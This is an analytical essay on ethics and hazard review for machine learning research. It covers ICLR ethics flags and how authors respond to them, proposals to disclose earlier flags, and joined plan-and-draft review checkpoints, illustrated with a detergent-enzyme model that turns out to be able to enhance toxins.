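Authors can easily write a broader impact statement without much thought. Prunkl and colleagues warned in 2021 that shallow statements could give readers a false sense of security and make ethics look like a formality. NeurIPS no longer requires a separate section on broader impact. ICML still does, but it lets authors use ready-made text to state that none of their work's consequences needs highlighting. This saves some work when a paper is harmless, but an author who has overlooked a hazard will probably use the same text.

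Conferences can also publish a paper with a warning. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 article on internet censorship, whose authors had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test access to websites. After a long debate, the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Other researchers could see from the warning that the committee had doubts about the method, but it did not help the people whose browsers had been used.

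### Do authors change research that reviewers flag?

Nishi and colleagues studied ICLR because it is the only one of the three conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged submissions. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Part of the rise is due to the conference's growth, as it received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. ICLR (2026) also treated breaches of its new rules on AI use as ethics violations, so some of the recent flags may concern undisclosed AI writing rather than harm.

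The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR rejected or their authors withdrew. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for later versions, using titles, surnames and terms from the abstracts. They checked 601 likely matches by hand and confirmed that 446 were the same project. For each of the 446, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

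| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as claims or a discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1.1% |

The bottom three rows cover the 76 papers (17%) in which the research itself changed. Some authors added safety evaluations or obtained consent or institutional review board approval. Others removed personal identifiers or restricted access to data.

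Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to find out why changes were so rare. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethics concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics scored the paper higher than the reviewers who had not raised the concern. Authors in that position had little reason to think that addressing the ethics concern would get the paper accepted elsewhere.

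Three authors agreed to an interview. One described the new version as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another thought some of the concerns were fair but saw the central criticism as being about presentation. That team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling. The third compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

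### How far can the 83% be trusted?

The study can't count projects abandoned because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. They found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. If, for illustration, one in ten of those projects had been abandoned because of the flag, adding these 141 to the 446 papers with later versions would raise the share in which the flag coincided with a real change from 17% to 37%. Most of the missing projects probably ended for other reasons or reappeared in a form the search missed, but nobody knows how many.

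The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected by ICLR nor withdrawn. A conference has the most influence over authors whose papers it is about to accept, because it can make acceptance conditional on a change, as NeurIPS did in 2020. The 83% therefore describes what happens after a conference has lost that influence.

Other weaknesses could make the 17% too high. Comparing two versions can't show why the authors changed something, and there was no comparison group of papers without flags. Some teams would have added a safety evaluation anyway. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to agree on labels, but they don't report how often they agreed independently. The three interviews, from 25 invitations, can suggest explanations but can't show how common each one is.

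The main limitation for hazard review is that the flags cover ethics in general. Of the 25 histories, four concerned harmful applications and six concerned privacy, security or safety. The rest were about fairness or research practice. Nishi and colleagues chose these cases for variety, so the cases can't be used to estimate how many of the 446 papers involved misuse or how many posed a risk of serious harm. Authors may respond much more readily to a warning that their model could help someone make a poison than to a complaint about a missing consent form, but the study doesn't measure this.

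A change of wording may also matter more in a hazard review. If reviewers think a dataset violates people's privacy, adding a paragraph about limitations does not fix the problem. Removing dangerous instructions from the text is the right remedy, as long as no earlier version is online.

### What can a conference still affect?

A conference has the clearest leverage over code, data and weights that the authors have not yet released. Programme chairs could accept a paper on condition that its authors keep the weights private or give them only to vetted users. Conferences now mostly encourage release. NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to publish code and data, and ICML considers whether code is available when deciding which papers to accept. These policies help other researchers check results, but they also give authors a reason to publish a hazardous tool before anyone has reviewed it. Reviewers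 of flagged papers should be able to waive the expectation of release, so that authors aren't marked down for being careful.

Conferences also decide which papers get the prestige of acceptance. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions for 2026, and an accepted paper can help its authors find a job or funding. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status if it later finds a violation of its Code of Ethics. But if one conference rejects a paper, its authors can usually submit it to another, where the reviewers may not know that the first conference flagged it.

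Flags might still influence what authors attempt next. Nishi and colleagues followed projects rather than people, so their study does not test this. Authors who ignore a flag on a finished paper may still choose a safer dataset for the next one, since changing a plan takes far less effort than repeating experiments. The interviews offer little support for this, however, because someone who thinks of review as a coin flip is unlikely to learn from it. A better test would compare the later projects of flagged authors with those of similar unflagged authors.

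Published rules might also discourage some projects before they begin. A student who knows that NeurIPS won't accept work aimed at making weapons more lethal may choose another subject, and that choice wouldn't appear in any record of flagged papers. This effect is plausible for plainly prohibited research, but weaker when authors don't see the hazard in their work.

### Should authors have to disclose earlier flags?

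Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should tell the new conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. The conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern. It would not have to accept the earlier judgment. The ordinary reviewers and area chair would not see the earlier review, its scores, or the name of the previous conference.

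The proposal deals with a real gap. If each of n reviewers independently has a chance q of raising a concern, the chance that nobody raises it at the next conference is:

chance of a missed concern = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of four reviewers independently has a 25% chance of raising the concern again, there is a 32% chance that none of them will. The 25% is probably too high. It comes from one reviewer in four raising the concern the first time, but the study includes only papers that somebody flagged. If the chance is 10% per reviewer, the chance that all four miss the concern is 66%. With disclosure, the concern would come up again every time, if authors are honest.

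NeurIPS and ICML could check some declarations against ICLR's public reviews. Flags on papers that NeurIPS or ICML rejected normally stay private, so those conferences would have to share records. In misconduct cases, NeurIPS may already pass the identities of offenders to sister conferences, and ICML may give other organisations the names of people who broke its ethics standards. But an ethics flag only raises a concern, and a conference should not treat it as a finding of misconduct. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to seek out a paper's earlier reviews, but a separate ethics reviewer could handle the declaration without breaking the anonymity of the ordinary review.

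One mistaken flag could follow a harmless paper from conference to conference, so an ethics reviewer who finds no problem should be able to close the matter permanently. With that safeguard, disclosing earlier flags seems worth trying, since it would add work only for flagged papers. It would make a concern harder to ignore, but the paper has often been public for months by then.

### Would an early pre-submission work better?

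The other main proposal is that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, early enough for authors to change their data collection or experiments. For misuse hazards, this is the more valuable proposal because reviewers could act before there is anything to post. Stanford already reviews AI grant proposals this way, but conferences could also reach researchers without grants.

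The timing would be difficult to enforce. ICLR already asks for an abstract, but only five days before the paper. Teams would have to submit the ethics form months earlier for it to be useful, when many don't know where they will send the work or whether it will succeed. A team could also finish the project before filing the form, then post a preprint while it waits. The three conferences would need to recognise one another's reviews, or a paper rejected by one would have to repeat the ethics review at the next. ICLR would also have to keep the plans private, which it doesn't usually do.

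Reading time is a fairly small obstacle. If two people had each spent ten minutes on a form for every one of the 19,525 ICLR submissions, the reading would have taken about 6,500 hours, or 22 minutes for each of the conference's 18,054 reviewers. Forms for abandoned projects would add to this. But as at arXiv, few of the readers would be experts on hazards. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching ethics reviewers more closely to the subject. Factual questions, like those a preprint server could ask, would help non-specialists pick out the few plans that an expert should read.

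Conferences could instead require evidence that somebody else had reviewed the plan. Prunkl and colleagues note that several networking conferences, including SIGCOMM, already require approval from an institutional review board for research involving users or their data. These conferences also reserve the right to judge the ethics of the paper. A machine learning conference could introduce a similar rule for a narrow group of projects, such as models trained on sensitive pathogen data, and accept a review by the authors' university, employer or funder. Authors without an institution would need somewhere else to apply for review.

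## How would two checkpoints work together on one project?

A plan review and a draft review can work as one process if the first records what the second will check. Before the project starts, a reader spends a few minutes on a short plan and decides whether a specialist should see it. The approval sets release conditions, such as publishing the paper but keeping the weights private, and lists events that would reopen the review, such as a new data source or a surprising test result. When the draft is ready, a reviewer compares it with the plan and closely reads only the parts that have changed, which should take much less time than a full review.

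### Who already links the plan to the release?

The closest existing design comes from the Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the research institute RAND. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), asks researchers to fill in one form with the proposal and another within eight weeks of starting or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. Researchers repeat both forms before publication, and the center's leaders compare the new answers with the earlier ones and look for unexpected hazards. The leaders can consult a board of internal and outside experts on difficult cases, but they make the final decision. They can decide that the researchers should publish in full, publish without the hazardous details, share the results only with people who need them, or not do the research. The framework's designers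 had tried it in a tabletop exercise and dry runs on RAND projects, which can establish that the forms are usable but can't measure how many hazards they would catch.

OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing the records of family doctors in England, has linked the two stages for years, though to protect patients and doctors rather than to prevent misuse. It approves each project for a stated purpose. Under its *Data access policy*, experienced researchers called co-pilots help outside users and check that their work stays within that purpose. Its *Publication of results policy*, updated in March 2026, requires approval before anyone submits a paper to a journal or preprint server. Two reviewers comment on the draft, and the health department then decides whether to approve it. If the authors change an approved paper, they must submit it for approval again.

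The last step is much like a check for differences. OpenSAFELY's *The Clinical DATAPAST Function* describes the official decision, then made by NHS England, as mainly a test of whether the researchers did what their application said. The reviewers' template has a separate question about any analysis outside the approved purpose. Researchers have a strong reason to comply because they can't take results out of the service until two trained checkers have approved them.

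The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, can write release conditions into a grant. Every applicant answers yes-or-no questions about misuse, and officials send some proposals to national security experts. According to Horizon Europe's *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), the experts can limit who receives particular results and set up an advisory board to follow the project. Their requirements become part of the contract. Under the EU's *Security issues information (Security section)* (2022), a team needs prior written approval to change its list of restricted results. But the experts' formal task is to protect classified information, so the scheme is a model for writing the contract rather than for judging dual-use research.

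When AI agents do the research, software could also pass warnings from one stage to the next. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety system that checks an agent's plan, its experiments and its draft. The experiment check becomes stricter if the plan raised a warning, and the draft check uses both earlier results when looking for hazardous details. Such a system could keep pace with a project that lasts only days, but if it wrongly judges the plan safe, its later checks might be less strict.

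### Who could run it, and why would teams comply?

In a company, the manager who assigns staff and processors could require the plan review, and a security team could run both checks. The company owns the computers and the weights, so it can refuse access, delay a release or discipline an employee who ignores the conditions. It could also overrule its own reviewers for commercial reasons. An outside member on the review board would help only if that person could take objections to someone other than the manager who wants the release.

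A university could extend a panel like Stanford's, which already reads grant applicants' plans, to check drafts as well. The university can withhold grant money or computing time at the start, but it can't easily stop a professor from uploading a preprint, so it could make the next allocation conditional on a completed draft check. A funder can write the same requirement into the grant, as the federal mitigation plan for pathogen research already can. Some American universities are also setting up networks of staff who help researchers decide which data to share. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad told the National Academies workshop that more institutions could do this, and warned against making researchers responsible for creating and running tiered access.

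Unaffiliated groups would need a funder, a preprint server or a volunteer panel to host both checkpoints. One funder, the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on the risks of advanced AI, invited independent researchers as well as institutions to apply to its 2024 call, *Biosecurity AI Research*. Applicants had to explain how they would handle security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones, and justify any limits on access to their results. These requirements cover most of what a joined review needs, but the call does not require a separate check of the finished paper.

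A funder keeps more influence if it doesn't pay everything in advance. The Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend, normally pays monthly in arrears after teams report on their milestones. Its *Application Guidance* also describes a final report that staff compare with the agreed outcomes. A hazard check could happen at the same time, and the last payment could depend on the result. However, the fund's *Clarification Questions* (2025) limits applications to people affiliated with an organisation. If a group pays for its own work and belongs to no organisation, nobody can withhold anything from it until it tries to post its work.

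### Eight weeks with a hazard in the plan

Suppose three researchers adapt an existing protein model to design enzymes for laundry detergent. They need a week to collect data, three weeks to train the model, two to test it and two to write the paper. A full draft review takes seven days, and a check of the differences takes two days. In the first version, the plan includes toxins in the training data, and the team intends to publish the weights.

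| Day | Plan review alone | Draft review alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team submits its plan | Team starts collecting data | Team submits its plan |
| 5 | Specialist persuades the team to leave out the toxins | Collection continues | Same agreement, and any new data source will reopen the review |
| 8–28 | Team trains on enzymes | Team trains on enzymes and toxins | Team trains on enzymes |
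| 29–55 | Team tests the model and writes the paper | Team does the same, and finds that the model handles toxins well | Team tests the model and writes the paper |
| 56 | Team posts the paper, code and weights | Team sends the draft to a reviewer | Team sends the draft and a list of its data to a reviewer |
| 58 | Already public | Reviewer is still reading | Reviewer finds no change of data, and the team posts everything |
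| 63 | Already public | Team posts the paper but withholds the weights | Already public |

Nearly all the benefit here comes from the plan review. If the team had only a draft review, it could still retrain the model without the toxins, but that would take three weeks, plus new tests and a new draft. It would withhold the weights instead, so detergent makers would lose a useful tool and the hazardous file would still exist.

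The second checkpoint adds two days, and the reviewer finds nothing. It would matter if the team broke its agreement, for example by putting the toxin data back on day 20 to improve a score. Nobody outside the team would know if plan review were the only checkpoint. With both checkpoints, the team should ask before adding the data, and if it doesn't, the reviewer could still notice on day 56 if the team filled in the list honestly.

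### Eight weeks with a surprise

In the second version, the plan lists only harmless enzymes. On day 33, a routine test on unfamiliar proteins shows that the model can also make toxins more potent.

| Day | Plan review alone | Draft review alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reader clears the plan | No review | Reader clears the plan but asks to hear of strong results on other kinds of protein |
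| 33 | Team sees the result and carries on | Team sees the result and carries on | Team sees the result, pauses and reports it |
| 35 | Work continues | Work continues | Specialist allows the enzyme work but rules out more toxin tests and any sharing of the weights |
| 40 | Team sends the weights to two collaborators | Team sends the weights to two collaborators | Team keeps the weights |
| 56 | Team posts the paper, code and weights | Team sends the draft to a reviewer | Team is still writing, two days late |
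| 58 | Already public | Reviewer is still reading | Team sends the draft to a reviewer |
| 60 | Already public | Reviewer is still reading | Team posts the paper without the toxin result, code or weights |
| 63 | Already public | Team posts the paper without the toxin result, code or weights | Already public |

Plan review alone misses the hazard because the plan was harmless. Draft review alone keeps the weights off the internet, but by then two collaborators have copies. With both reviews, the specialist hears of the result while the team still has the only copy. This reduces the hazard but doesn't eliminate it, because a skilled reader might still rebuild the model from the paper.

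This version favours the joined design because the team runs the right test, understands the result and reports it. If the team had never tried the model on other proteins, the draft would match the plan and the reviewer would clear it in two days. Somebody reading the whole draft might have asked for that test. A reviewer who reads only the differences between the plan and the draft can also miss a hazard that the plan reviewer overlooked, because it appears in both. A sensible precaution would be to have someone who hasn't seen the plan review read a random sample of drafts in full, perhaps one in 20.

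### How many hazards would both reviews catch?

The yardstick of coverage, recognition and leverage gives a rough answer. With invented figures:

- plan review: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18%
- draft review: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24%
- both, if their misses are independent: 1 − (0.82 × 0.76) ≈ 38%

The last line multiplies the two chances of a miss, 82% and 76%, to get a 62% chance that a hazard escapes both reviews. Michael Imperiale described the idea behind this to the National Academies workshop as a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each layer of control has holes but several layers together block most dangers. A second review adds much less protection if it tends to miss the same hazards as the first.

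They probably do line up, because the groups that escape one review tend to escape the other. A student with a rented processor and no grant has nobody to approve the plan and nobody to hold the draft. Independence would put only 24 of 100 hazardous projects outside both reviews (0.6 × 0.4). Suppose instead that all 40 projects with a plan review are among the 60 with a draft review, so that 40 projects have neither. The total then changes as follows:

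- plan review catches 18 of the 40 projects that get both reviews
- draft review catches 40% of the other 22, or about 9
- draft review catches 40% of the 20 projects that only it covers, or 8

The two reviews now catch about 35 of the 100 hazards instead of 38. Plan and draft reviewers may also tend to miss the same hazards. Of the 40 projects with both reviews, plan reviewers notice the hazard in 20 and draft reviewers in 32. If draft reviewers notice all 20 hazards that plan reviewers notice, they notice only 12 of the other 20, instead of the 16 expected if the reviews were independent, and the total falls to 33. In principle it could fall as low as 24, the number the draft review would catch alone, if the plan review caught nothing that the draft review would have missed.

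Two joined reviews would probably work better than two separate ones. Draft reviewers can see surprises that no plan could have contained, so the two reviews' blind spots may overlap less than their coverage does. Agreeing on release conditions in advance should also make late changes easier. If this raised the leverage of draft review from 0.5 to 0.7 in the projects with both reviews, the total would rise from 33 to about 36.

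Even so, improving either review would not help with the 40 projects that go through neither. Reviewing the drafts of half of them would catch another eight hazards, nearly as many as the nine caught by adding plan review to draft review for the projects already covered.

### Tiers of scrutiny and tiers of access

Participants in the National Academies workshop discussed two kinds of tier. One kind, tiers of scrutiny, sets how closely reviewers examine a project. One participant thought the strongest measures should be limited to the most serious threats, and several wanted clear thresholds for deciding which projects pose them. A design that joins the two checkpoints depends on tiers of scrutiny, because reviewers can't spend hours on every plan.

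Tiers of access determine who may use the result. Some participants suggested starting with limited access and widening it as people assess the risks. Jim Brase argued that tiered policies are very difficult to implement effectively because the choice over biological design systems is all-or-nothing and control is lost after any release. An expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues similarly said that information shared with the government on a "need-to-know" basis is very hard to control afterwards.

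Brase's objection is strong against any plan that relies on passing files to trusted people. It is weaker against tiers of scrutiny, since a reviewer can examine a project closely and still give a plain yes or no to its release. It is also a reason to decide on release early, while the team can still choose a different model or build a service to run for users on its own machines.

### Reviewer time and delay

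A joined review could take less reviewer time than reading every draft in full. Suppose that an institution has 1,000 projects a year:

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the plans | 10 minutes each | 167 |
| Specialist reading | 50 plans at 3 hours each | 150 |
| Reopened reviews | 30 at 2 hours each | 60 |
| Compare drafts with plans | 15 minutes each | 250 |
| Total | | 627 |

This is about a third of a full-time job, compared with 2,000 hours if reviewers spent two hours reading every draft. Neither figure includes the time researchers spend on forms. Atanda and colleagues estimate that their first form takes under 30 minutes and their second takes an hour, which could come to 1,500 hours across 1,000 projects, not counting repeats. An institution could save much of that time by requiring the second form only for projects that the first review flagged or an event reopened.

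*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* offers a model for sorting papers quickly, though it concerns the evidence behind claims about AI safety rather than hazards. The 2026 proposal starts with one question that most authors can answer in minutes, and it limits its confidential expert panel to five papers per conference. This limit keeps the workload predictable, but a hazard review should apply it only to routine cases so that the panel can read every dangerous paper.

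These estimates could soon be too low. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), ethics boards may have to handle many more proposals as AI systems begin to write them. If agents submitted ten times as many plans, a reader who spends ten minutes on each would need ten times as many hours.

A few reviewers can hold up many more researchers, as happened at OpenSAFELY. Mehrkar (2024), the one doctor who advised on every paper, called himself a "single point of failure" in *Clinical Data Publication, Advisory and Support Team (Clinical DATAPAST)*. He proposed extending the time allowed for advice from two weeks to four and letting colleagues share the work. That December, OpenSAFELY (2024) acknowledged delays to its users. It planned to hand the reviews to independent clinicians from around April 2025, but its March 2026 policy still relied on its own institute's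 staff.

Authors there could expect to wait two to four weeks for advice and about two more for a decision. On an eight-week project, that would add half to three quarters of the original working time. A rival could also publish first. If rivals are 60 days behind on average, the delay formula gives a 37% to 50% chance of this during a wait of four to six weeks, but only 3% during a two-day check. An institution that can't promise an answer within a few days should probably check only flagged projects and let the rest post immediately.

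### Small groups and box-ticking

The same form burdens a small group more than a large one. A company can employ someone who has answered the questions many times, while a student has to work out what they mean. Participants in the National Academies workshop noted that smaller organisations may lack the resources for in-depth reviews. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative added that computational work is easy to move, so people could avoid controls by setting up elsewhere. A shared review desk, paid for by large funders and free to use, would reduce the burden on small groups. It might also make people a little less likely to move their work if its approval got their papers posted faster on a preprint server.

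Repeating a form also makes it easier to answer without thinking. Atanda and colleagues expect the final assessment to go faster because researchers can copy their earlier answers, but researchers who do this may not check whether those answers are still true. Reviewers can become careless too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human review "may become perfunctory" and that no single safeguard is enough.

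Researchers can acknowledge a danger without doing much about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Of the 31 that recognised the potential for misuse, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure. Some authors may have taken precautions they didn't mention, such as withholding code, which was missing from 43% of all the papers. None of the authors who left it out said that security was the reason. Still, a reviewer who asked these teams only whether they had considered misuse would have passed many of them.

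Release conditions are harder to satisfy with words alone, because a reviewer can check whether the weights are online, whether the data list has grown and whether the team ran the test it promised. The final form should therefore ask for evidence that the team met each condition in the approval, rather than ask the authors to describe the risks again.
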